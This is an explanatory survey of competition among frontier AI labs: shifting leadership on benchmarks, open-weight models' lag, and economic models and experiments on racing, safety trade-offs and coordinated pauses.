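The lead passed from one company to another six times in a year. Of the eight models that beat the previous record, challengers built six and the reigning leader built two, much as in Reinganum's series of inventions. But the margins were often too small to mean much. Grok 4 beat o3 by less than 0.2 points, while the uncertainty in each score was several points. Release dates are also an imperfect guide to who is ahead in research, since labs don't release some of their best models.

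Anthropic then took the lead on another index, compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was well ahead of the best freely available model in June 2026. In November, Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* that Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second.

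Four companies have held the top position since early 2025, and three of them, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have stayed close to it. Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, was not far behind, with a score of 155.1 on Epoch AI's index. This is an oligopoly with a changing leader, and it is less open than the 14 companies of 2024 might suggest, because xAI is the only recent entrant among them to have taken the lead, which it held for about a month.

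### How far behind the free models are

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what the leaders can charge. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January; its earlier estimate was three months. The lag is longer for some abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about seven months for a test of visual and spatial reasoning. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a cyber lag of four to seven months.

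An open model can be only a few months behind closed models and still be much less capable than the best of them. In June, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, which a closed model had reached only 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 already scored 60. Interconnects also considers closed models more robust than open ones with similar scores, particularly when a user keeps bringing new kinds of problems.

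Still, buyers do not always need the best model. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged that the Chinese open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and other tasks that had lifted Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. Tunguz calculated that the typical leading open-weight model was about 15% cheaper to use than GPT-5.2, and the cheapest about 90% cheaper.

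A company that stopped improving its model could not charge monopoly prices for long, because the price of a fixed level of ability is falling fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Answering a PhD-level science question with 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, about 0.04 cents. The rate varies with the test, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* also reports that models that run on a single consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

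If training costs halve every eight months, the cost of matching a fixed target falls to about 35% of its previous level each year, but spending at the frontier is rising. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. A typical one-gigawatt data centre needs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. These sums pay for serving customers as well as for research, so they do not refute Goldstein and Salib's claim that training is a modest part of the total. But they make Goldstein and Salib's $1 billion example look dated, and only a few companies can afford to spend this much to stay at the frontier.

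Open-weight labs may struggle to keep up with the leaders. Interconnects predicts that the Chinese ones will run short of funding before the closed labs do, and that the effect will show in their models three to nine months later. If that happens, competition from open-weight models, one of the main limits on the leaders' prices, will weaken.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The strongest reason to expect a lasting lead is Korinek and Vipra's feedback loop, in which better AI builds better AI. Late-2026 reports from two of the leading labs differ on how far it has gone. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November by the evaluator METR, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up.

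Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. By the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, was saying that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. These reports are what one would expect to see early on if Anthropic were pulling away, but they do not prove that it is, because the two labs measured different things.

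Faster research does not by itself lengthen a lead, though. Suppose one lab is three months ahead and each lab's speed depends only on how good its own AI is. At some level of ability, AI doubles the speed of research. The leader reaches that level first and works twice as fast as the follower for three months, so its lead grows from three months of progress at the old speed to six. Then the follower reaches the same level and doubles its speed too. It is now further behind in ability but still three months behind in time, and that three-month gap stays the same however many more times both labs accelerate.

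The lead grows in time as well as in progress only if the leader has something that the follower does not get three months later. If the follower never found out how to double its speed, it would be behind by 15 months of old-speed progress after a year, instead of six. Imitation shortens the lead, because a follower that can copy the leader's methods doesn't have to wait until its own AI is good enough to find them.

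### What would make a monopoly last

A patent race ends because the law forbids the loser from using the invention. AI labs have no comparable protection for what their models can do, so a rival that makes the same discovery a month later can sell it. Being first is therefore worth only a few months' profit unless the leader can turn its lead into another barrier to competition.

Secrecy might help a leader keep its lead. A lab that sells its best model lets rivals distill it by training on its answers. Keeping the model for internal research prevents this but gives up sales. This would be attractive if the model were worth more as a researcher than as a product, which becomes likelier as AI does more of the research. But secrecy can also hurt the leader in Fudenberg's model, where hidden progress allows a laggard to leapfrog. When labs hide their internal models, the leader does not know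 how large its lead is, and a laggard may not know that it should give up.

Secrets leak when staff leave, so a lasting monopoly would probably also require control of scarce inputs such as chips. A lab with a better model could keep extending its lead if it earned more money, bought chips that rivals then could not get, and used them to build a still better model. But several companies can currently buy or make advanced chips, and a chipmaker has good reason to keep more than one customer. Goldstein and Salib consider the markets for chips more concentrated than the market for models, so the firm with a lasting monopoly might be a chip company rather than an AI lab.

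The economist Joshua Gans thinks that some firm will win the AI economy, but doubts that it will be one of the current favourites. He notes that in the 1990s many people, himself included, expected the telephone companies to dominate the internet because they owned the lines into people's homes. Google, which did not yet exist, came closer to dominating it by solving the problem of finding things online.

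If secrets keep leaking, customers keep switching and investors keep funding the companies in second and third place, companies will probably take turns leading, each with a few profitable months. Sudden, unpredictable breakthroughs would have the same effect, since they give laggards a chance to overtake the leader. To get rid of its rivals, a leader would then have to buy them or outlast their funding, and competition authorities could object to the purchases.

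A lasting monopoly becomes more likely if AI makes research steadier and more cumulative, so that the lab with the best AI reliably produces the next leading AI, and if that lab can keep its methods and chips from its rivals. Governments could still break up or take over such a lab. These models also don't rule out that a rival that can no longer catch up would try to hold the leader back.

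## Speed against safety in a race

In the races described so far, a lab could get ahead only by spending more, but it can also do so by testing less. A lab that skips three months of safety work gains three months on its rivals, but if its AI then causes a disaster, the rivals suffer too. Several economists and AI researchers have modeled races with this shared risk.

### How a lead pays for safety

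*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this kind. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's precautions affect this risk, because the other teams never finish.

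A team gets 1 if it succeeds in building the AI and 1 − e if a rival does, while a disaster gives every team 0. The term e is the teams' enmity, or how much each of them loses if another wins. If e is 0, a team does not care who builds the AI, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − D. The follower therefore compares two payoffs:

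- from overtaking: s − D
- from letting the leader win: (1 − e)s

The leader wants as much safety as possible without tempting the follower to overtake. It can raise s until the two payoffs are equal, at s = D/e. If D/e is more than 1, the leader can choose complete safety.

If D is 0.3 and e is 1, the leader's safety is 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. The follower would give up every precaution to win, so the leader can stay ahead only if its safety is no greater than its lead. If e is 0.5, the leader's safety doubles to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The follower could still overtake by cutting its own safety to just below 0.3, but it would gain nothing, because letting the leader win is also worth 0.3 to it. If e is 0.3 or less, the leader can take every precaution.

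An e of 1 is the winner-takes-all case, in which a losing team is no better off than it would be after a disaster. But a business contest can have a much lower e even if the winner takes the whole market. Suppose a company would earn $100 billion by winning and nothing by losing, and its owners would count a disaster, including the danger to their own lives, as a loss of $900 billion. Losing is then $100 billion worse than winning, while a disaster is $1,000 billion worse, so e is 0.1, and a lead of 0.1 is enough for complete safety.

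In general, e is the prize divided by the sum of the prize and the extra loss from a disaster. It approaches 1 if losing means conquest or death, or if a firm cares only about its own bankruptcy and losing the race would bankrupt it anyway. An enormous prize therefore makes a race more dangerous unless the contestants fear the disaster more than they want the prize.

### What rivals know about each other

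The model also lets teams differ in what they know. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. The larger µ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
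| Only its own | 19% | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 23% | 42% | 67% |

In this model, more enmity and more teams make the race more dangerous. Surprisingly, more information usually does too. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if that capability is low, but it is then likely to win only if all its rivals are also weak, which is rare. When capabilities are public, the leader takes large risks whenever the runner-up is close behind, however capable both are. But for some values, making capabilities public reduces the danger. If µ is 1 and e is 0.5, two teams have a 56% chance of disaster when each knows only its own capability and a 42% chance when both capabilities are public.

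In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins, however small the margin. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes that assumption in a race between two states for a dangerous military technology. It adds a parameter, m, for decisiveness, which sets how much a lead in score improves a state's odds of winning. The odds depend on the difference between the scores, not on the ratio between the contestants' efforts as in Tullock's formula. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 5 and 98% if m is 20. The 2013 model is the limit as m approaches infinity.

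When both states know that they are equally capable, their equations imply that each chooses safety of 2/(em), up to a maximum of 1. If one state is ahead, the leader is more careful than the follower. With e at 1, the equations give these chances of disaster:

| Leader's advantage in capability | m = 4 | m = 10 | m infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 46% | 71% | 70% |
| 1 | 15% | 18% | 0% |

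Learning how capable a rival is can therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, because states compete less when they discover a wide gap in capability and cut safety drastically when they discover a narrow one. Averaging over the possible gaps, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, but the bottom row is an exception. If the higher score always wins, a follower that far behind cannot overtake even a completely careful leader, so the leader has no reason to reduce safety.

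They also found that a race is more dangerous if the loser's technology can also cause a disaster. Each state's caution then protects both, so each has a reason to leave the caution to the other.

The race for the atomic bomb shows that not knowing a rival's progress can cause haste. The United States pressed ahead partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known Germany would fail to build a bomb, he would have done nothing to help.

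The frontier labs of 2026 look more like competitors in a close race, although each still knows more about its own unreleased models than about its rivals'.

In the model from *International Races for Risky Technologies* (Emery-Xu et al., 2022), a wider gap between leader and follower raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. Players learn about a technology over time and can either wait or build a version they do not fully understand. A follower that dreads its rival's victory and expects to fall further behind has little to gain from waiting.

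### Whether more competitors make it worse

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found that a race between two players can be more dangerous than a race among many. Each player in the model chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but the risk of catastrophe for everyone depends on whoever has the loosest restrictions. A player that is more careful than its least careful rival gives up strength without making anybody safer, so all the players end up equally reckless. The player that most wants to win determines how reckless they all are.

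In a crowded field, a slightly stronger technology does less to improve a player's chance of winning, so players gain less by loosening restrictions. Two is therefore the worst number of players, but only if the prize is modest. Polborn's formula implies that adding a third player makes the race more reckless if the player keenest to win values winning more than it fears the catastrophe.

Polborn gives the historical example of the fear that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American bomb project, would not go ahead if the chance was more than about three in a million. Calculations put it slightly lower, and the project continued. Polborn doubts that anyone could have known the chance so precisely, noting that an early hydrogen bomb released two and a half times the energy its designers had calculated.

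*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that more firms make a race more dangerous. It assumes that an industry's firms divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of disaster but delays AGI. When more firms share the same pool, they shift resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

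With enough firms competing, AGI is so risky that reaching it has negative expected value even for the winner. Suppose a safe AGI is worth $100 billion to the firm that builds it, and a disaster would cost every firm $150 billion. If the chance of disaster is 30%, reaching AGI is worth $25 billion on average. If competition raises that chance to 50%, the average falls to minus $25 billion. The critical market size in this example is the number of firms that raises the risk to 40%, where the expected value is zero.

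Firms still race when the market is larger than that. At a 50% risk, a firm would expect to lose $75 billion if it let a rival win and $25 billion if it won. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This could explain why some AI company leaders warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while investing billions in the race.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on risk depends on how many firms are competing. If there are fewer than a critical number, firms use some of the extra resources to make AGI safer and the risk falls, but with more firms than that, the risk rises. Restricting computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in a market with few firms.

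The assumption of a fixed pool fits AI reasonably well in the short run, when chips and experienced researchers are scarce, but less well over several years, because a new lab can attract money and people that would not otherwise have gone into AI.

### When shared ruin cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) examines the moment when either of two players could release an AGI. Suppose releasing it costs $100 billion and it has an 80% chance of being safe. A safe AGI is worth $400 billion to whoever releases it first, while an unsafe one costs each player $2 trillion.

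The first mover expects to win $320 billion, pay $100 billion and lose $400 billion from the risk of ruin, for a net loss of $180 billion. A player that lets its rival go first faces the same risk of ruin and wins nothing, so it expects to lose $400 billion. Going first is therefore the better choice, even though it loses money on average.

The $400 billion expected loss from ruin appears on both sides of this comparison and cancels out, so going first is better than following whenever a safe AGI is worth more than $125 billion. Going first is profitable in itself only if a safe AGI is worth more than $625 billion. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". If the loss from ruin doubled, the upper limit would rise to $1.125 trillion but the lower one would stay at $125 billion, so a worse disaster widens the region without deterring anyone from going first.

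The rush weakens if the runner-up gets a share of the winnings, because there is then less to gain from being first. In the example, the limits change as follows, in billions of dollars:

| Runner-up's share | Going first beats following above | Going first is profitable above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 125 | 625 |
| 25% | 250 | 833 |
| 40% | 625 | 1,042 |
| 44% | 1,125 | 1,125 |

The suicide region disappears if the follower receives about 44% of the winnings. With an equal split, going first is never better than following, because the first mover also has to pay the $100 billion. At the original value of $400 billion, a follower's share of just over 34% is enough to make each player prefer to follow.

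Making the first mover pay a penalty if its AGI is unsafe can also weaken the rush, since the penalty falls on only one player and does not cancel out. But without any sharing, the penalty would have to be $1.1 trillion to stop a player from going first for a $400 billion prize. Tan proposes that developers put up money in advance, but accepts that nobody could put up enough to cover human extinction.

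Tan also predicts that a smaller disaster, often called a warning shot, would not stop the race. If it only convinced the players that ruin would be worse than they had thought, the lower limit would not change. If it convinced them that an AGI was 50% likely to be safe instead of 80%, the lower limit would rise only from $125 billion to $200 billion.

The risk of ruin no longer cancels out if a player thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose a lab believes its own AGI is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%. It expects going first to spare it $200 billion of damage, twice the cost of releasing the AGI, so it would go first even if a safe AGI earned it nothing. Every lab may believe it is the more careful one, and a lab that believes this will hurry more the more it fears ruin. A lab that thought its rival was more careful would be more willing to wait.

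The main weakness of Tan's argument is that it compares going first only with letting the rival go first. If neither player releases an AGI, neither pays the cost or risks ruin, and both are better off than they would be with an expected loss of $180 billion or more. A player that trusted its rival to keep waiting would wait too, as long as the AGI was in the suicide region. Tan's result therefore applies to a race in which each player expects the other to go ahead.

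### Waiting for a rival to make the mistakes

Most AI failures would not kill everyone, so firms can learn from them, and a firm may prefer that a rival discover them. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release an AI product now or test it privately and decide later. If a firm releases an unsafe product, it pays for some of the damage and withdraws the product. Its rival learns from the failure, and learns more if the two products are similar. If the product is safe, the firm that released first keeps most of the later market.

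This example uses invented figures to show how such firms can end up in a race to the bottom. Both products are safe or both are unsafe, with equal probability. A safe product earns $10 billion now and $20 billion later, and an unsafe one costs $12 billion in liability. Firms that are in the market at the same time share these sums equally, except that a firm that entered alone keeps 80% of the later market. Private tests are perfect. The expected profits, in billions of dollars, are:

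| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 5 | 2 |
| Firm releases now | 7 | 4.5 |

Each firm does better by releasing now, whatever its rival does. So both release untested products and expect $4.5 billion each, although they would expect $5 billion each if both waited.

Firms can also be too cautious. Suppose instead that tests reveal nothing, the products have only a 20% chance of being safe, liability is $6.25 billion and a firm that enters alone keeps 60% of the later market. Releasing a product now loses $3 billion on average, but learning whether it is safe is worth $4 billion later. A firm that went first would bear the whole loss and keep only $2.4 billion of the gain, so neither does, even though together they would gain $1 billion if one did.

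In the full model, as the risk that a product is unsafe rises, the firms move from a race to the bottom to too few releasing early. At still higher risk, neither would release early even if they cooperated. A race to the bottom is more likely if going first brings a bigger advantage or if the products are similar. Similarity matters because a firm gains most from being first when its rival's product also turns out to be safe.

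In some cases, each firm would wait if it expected the other to wait, and release early if it expected the other to release early. Choi and colleagues attribute the resulting race to a fear of missing out. As in the earlier example of labs choosing between sharing and secrecy, the outcome depends on what each firm believes the other will do.

### Experiments with people and language models

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a simple AI race online. They recruited 471 people and analysed the choices of 338. Each person played a company racing against one rival. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff.

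The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of game money, and tied players split it. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of that player's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

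The researchers predicted that people would choose unsafe development less often when the maximum risk of a setback was 90% than when it was 60%, but this did not happen. People's general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either. The payoffs may help explain why the higher risk had so little effect. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose safe development would each earn 59 units. With the maximum risk at 90%, a player who made one unsafe choice against such a rival would win outright with only a 10% chance of a setback, and would earn about 99 units on average.

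The researchers added the 10% group later. People in it seem to have made somewhat more unsafe choices than the others, although one caption in the paper gives the opposite result.

Players most clearly responded to each other's choices. In one analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice more than doubled if the rival had just made one. The evidence that falling behind causes unsafe choices is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just chosen safe development, the player who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed analyses. In the simpler analyses, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to make unsafe choices. The researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns need testing in a new experiment.

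*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) gave the same game to seven AI language models, keeping the three risk levels and adding races with up to five players. It first tested the models' understanding of the game with 41 questions. Models that recalled the rules well were sometimes poor at tracking the race or calculating expected payoffs. Giving the models the correct arithmetic, or changing how they had to label their answers, could change their later choices even though the game was the same.

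The models had no common strategy. Some with similar rates of unsafe choices responded quite differently to the level of risk, to their rivals' choices and to being ahead or behind. Adding more players also affected the models differently. Since relabelling the answers can change a model's play, these results are a poor guide to how AI agents would behave in a real race.

A laboratory game can show whether players respond to their rivals as a theory predicts under the incentives it describes. But a game with a prize of 100 units cannot show how much safety an AI lab would give up for a trillion dollars, or for control over the future. These games also had no shared hazard. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player who fell behind kept what they had earned. A game in which one player's setback wiped out both players' earnings would test Tan's argument better, even with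 a small prize.

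## Whether rivals can slow down or stop together

The players in Tan's model rush because neither expects the other to wait. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with this exchange and examines why firms that would all rather stop might fail to do so.

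### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so a promise to stop is worthless unless somebody can enforce it. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* argues that the race is closer to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to stop if the other stops and to race if the other races. In a stag hunt, two sides that trust each other can stop without an enforcer.

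Whether a side would keep to a pause depends on the risk that superintelligence causes a disaster. Suppose winning is worth 1, a disaster is worth −9 to each side, and nothing changes if nobody builds superintelligence. A side that builds it alone then expects to gain only if the risk is below 10%. At a 5% risk, it expects to gain 0.5, so it would break the pause. At 15%, it expects to lose 0.5, so it would rather keep the pause going.

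The harm from losing to the other side doesn't affect that calculation, because a side whose rival has paused cannot lose, but it does raise the amount of trust a pause requires. With a 15% risk and evenly matched sides, a harm of 1 means each side must be at least 63% sure that the other will pause, and a harm of 5 means each must be at least 84% sure. A race is therefore harder to stop when the losers expect to be conquered than when they expect to lose money, even if a pause would suit everybody.

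### When a firm would rather stop

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms each advance a technology at the same speed until they choose to stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. Progress raises a firm's own profits and lowers its rival's. It also creates a yearly chance of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. That chance depends only on the more advanced of the two technologies, and it disappears once both firms have stopped.

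A firm that expects its rival to stop should stop too if continuing would raise its profits by a smaller percentage than the chance of disaster. Suppose its future profits are worth $100 billion and another month of development would raise them by 1%, or $1 billion. If that month carries a 0.5% chance of a disaster that wipes out those profits, the expected loss is $0.5 billion and the firm continues. If the chance is 2%, the expected loss is $2 billion and the firm stops. A firm with ten times the profits would stop at the same point, because both the gain and the loss would be ten times as large.

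Rivalry delays this point because a firm can also gain by taking its rival's customers. Suppose the hazard starts at 2% a year and doubles every year. A firm whose rival never got started can raise its profits by only 4% a year, so it would stop after one year, when the hazard reaches 4%. A firm that is level with its rival can raise its profits by 8% a year, so it would stop after two years, when the hazard reaches 8%. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees at once when the other stops, the leading technology always stops between these two points.

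Neither firm goes past the two-year mark. If one stops there, the other sees this and knows that its rival's technology will stay where it is. Advancing would then add less to its profits than the hazard would take away, so it stops too. Either firm can therefore end the danger for both by stopping. For a firm that carries on, the best outcome is that its rival stands still, and even then the extra profit would not make up for the risk. The same reasoning applies to more than two firms.

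This result is more hopeful than Tan's, and it doesn't depend on a treaty or regulator. In this model, a player that holds back gives its rival a reason to hold back too, whereas in Tan's it only lets the rival go first.

### When nobody can see the stop

The argument breaks down if a firm can stop without its rival noticing. During the delay, the firm that stopped falls behind and the hazard continues. Fudenberg and Koh work through an example in which racing would bring a disaster after one year on average, if one reads their unit of time as a year. For every $1 billion of a firm's current annual profit, their formulas give these values for what it can expect:

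| What happens | Value to the firm ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 10.0 |
| It stops first, and its rival notices after 1 year on average | 4.7 |
| It stops first, and its rival notices after 15 years on average | 1.2 |
| Both race until disaster | 1.2 |
| It stops first, and its rival never notices | 0.7 |

If the average delay in detecting a stop is longer than 15 years, a firm that expects its rival to race until it sees a stop does best to race too. Both can then race until disaster, although stopping together would be worth more than eight times as much. Stopping together is still an equilibrium, so slow detection makes ruin possible but not certain. A delay of 15 years is also fifteen times the average wait for the disaster in this example, so slow detection alone seems unlikely to make two well-informed firms race to ruin.

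Shorter detection delays cause a milder problem, because each firm would rather stop second. With an average delay of one year, a firm that does not yet know its rival has stopped can expect $6.9 billion, compared with $4.7 billion for a firm that stops first. Each may therefore hold out, hoping the other will stop first. If detection is fast, the extra racing is short, lasting on average for a time comparable to the detection delay, because racing together costs both firms more than either gains by stopping second.

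### How much trust it takes

Fudenberg and Koh regard doubt about the rival as more damaging than delay. They suppose that each firm might be "crazy", meaning that it will never stop whatever happens. Trust is the probability that a rival is not of this kind. In the same example, with an average detection delay of two years, there are three regions:

- **Below about 9% trust**, every equilibrium is a race to disaster, because a firm that stops is too unlikely to see its rival follow.
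- **Between about 9% and 17%**, the firms may stop together or race until disaster. Each will stop if it expects the other to stop at the same moment, but neither will go first.
- **Above about 17%**, stopping first is worth the gamble, so two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. At 50% trust, the chance that they do is at most about 4%.

Faster detection can prevent the two firms from stopping together. At 10% trust, they could stop together if the average detection delay were 24 months, but they would always race to disaster if it were 15 months. With the shorter delay, each would rather keep racing until it had proof that the other had stopped, so neither would stop at the agreed moment. If the delay fell below 10 months, stopping first would become worthwhile and the firms would be in the high-trust region.

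These thresholds are low because the example's hazard is so high. A somewhat less dangerous technology can be harder to stop. For example, if the average wait for disaster were 20 months instead of 12, with a detection delay of two years, the middle region would vanish and firms would need about 38% trust to avoid certain ruin.

Stopping is also simpler in the model than it would be for AI labs. A lab that stopped training could start again, so its rivals would have to keep checking. It might also slow down instead of stopping, which is harder for rivals to detect.

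### What slowing down costs one lab

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Slower progress gives safety research more time, but it also means more months spent with dangerous systems. In the main version of the model, the extra time for safety research has the larger effect.

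Suppose one of three labs considers arriving a month later. Discounting lowers its expected payoff by 0.25%, and worse odds of winning lower it by another 2.5%, so it will accept the delay only if its own chance of surviving improves by at least 2.75%. But each lab causes only a third of the industry's hazard, so one lab delaying brings only a third of the benefit of all three delaying. A month of delay by all three would have to reduce the total hazard by three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%, before any one of them would choose to delay.

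Gan calls this figure the racing hurdle and divides it into three parts: 0.25 percentage points for discounting, 0.5 for the share of the hazard that falls on rivals, and 7.5 for the contest over the prize. Under a common rule, all three labs slow down together, so no lab's odds of winning change and the calculation includes the whole reduction in hazard. The hurdle is then only 0.25%.

The effect on speed is large:

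| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capabilities | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs with no contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If only one lab slows to the pace the common rule sets, its two rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is about 27% of the reduction the same rule would bring if it bound all three labs.

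The contest does not have to be very decisive to have this effect. In Gan's model, the prize is half of the labs' combined value, and the losers keep their shares of the other half. A lab that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins the prize only 55% of the time. If the contest were twice as decisive, the labs would put 95% of their computing power into capabilities and the chance of catastrophe would be 81%.

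In the model, publishing every discovery immediately would slow the labs as much as a common rule would, because no lab could get ahead and each would bear the full hazard created by its own research. Gan acknowledges that real labs publish late and keep some work private, and that foreign rivals could read what they publish.

### What Gan assumed

The first row of that table is an input to the model. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that chose the figures by judgment. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capabilities, and then set the strength of the contest so that labs would choose that share. The size of the prize, the discount rate and the effect of safety research on the hazard rest on other assumptions. The contest therefore dominates the 8.3% hurdle largely because of how Gan set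 up the model.

At a 25% chance of catastrophe, the lower case that Gan considers, the results are less dramatic:

| | 75% case | 25% case |
|---|---|---|
| Racing hurdle | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Hurdle under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Chance of catastrophe under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Part of the improvement due to removing the contest | 65% | 44% |

Removing the contest seems to have a larger effect before the labs' disregard for each other's losses is removed than after, so the last row is an average of the two orders. In the 25% case, the labs' disregard matters more than the contest.

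The model assumes that labs spend half their computing power on capabilities. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of contest would make them spend that much, so the model conflicts with its own assumption. Surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5% to 10%. Those estimates are not specific to a rapid takeoff, which is presumably more dangerous, but they show how much the model depends on this probability.

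The common rule almost halts research by limiting it to 0.06% of computing power. Research would still reach the end of the takeoff period in 69 months, but only because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which would give the labs about 2,900 times as much by then. A rule that strict might also slow chip purchases.

Gan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh about whether labs need an enforcer, mainly because their models give labs different options. In Gan's model, each lab chooses a pace once and keeps to it, so none can reward a rival for slowing down. A lab could improve its odds of winning by secretly speeding up under the common rule, so the labs face a prisoner's dilemma. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can watch and respond to each other, and past a certain level of danger neither wants to continue alone. Real labs can also respond to each other, so Gan's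 27% figure may understate what one lab's restraint can achieve if rivals are looking for a reason to follow it.

### When a moratorium serves a country's interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply similar reasoning to two countries. Each chooses between pausing, which makes its AI completely safe, and racing, which improves its odds of winning but gives its AI a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe for both. Their model allows a catastrophe to be many times worse than losing to a hated rival, whereas in the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues it is never worse.

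Suppose a safe win is worth 1 and losing safely is worth nothing. The formulas in the paper's appendix give the cost of a catastrophe above which both countries pause:

| Situation | Both may pause above | Both always pause above |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched, winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Same, but with more technological uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Same as the first row, but losing safely is worth 0.3 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
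| Same as the first row, but one country is well ahead | 3.6 | 3.6 |

In each of the first three rows, the game is a stag hunt for values between the two figures. Each country pauses if it trusts the other to pause, and otherwise both race.

Uncertainty helps rivals pause together because it makes racing less useful. A country that races while an equally matched rival pauses wins 82% of the time in the first row, but only 68% in the second, where uncertainty is greater. A smaller advantage for the winner also helps, because the loser has less to fear.

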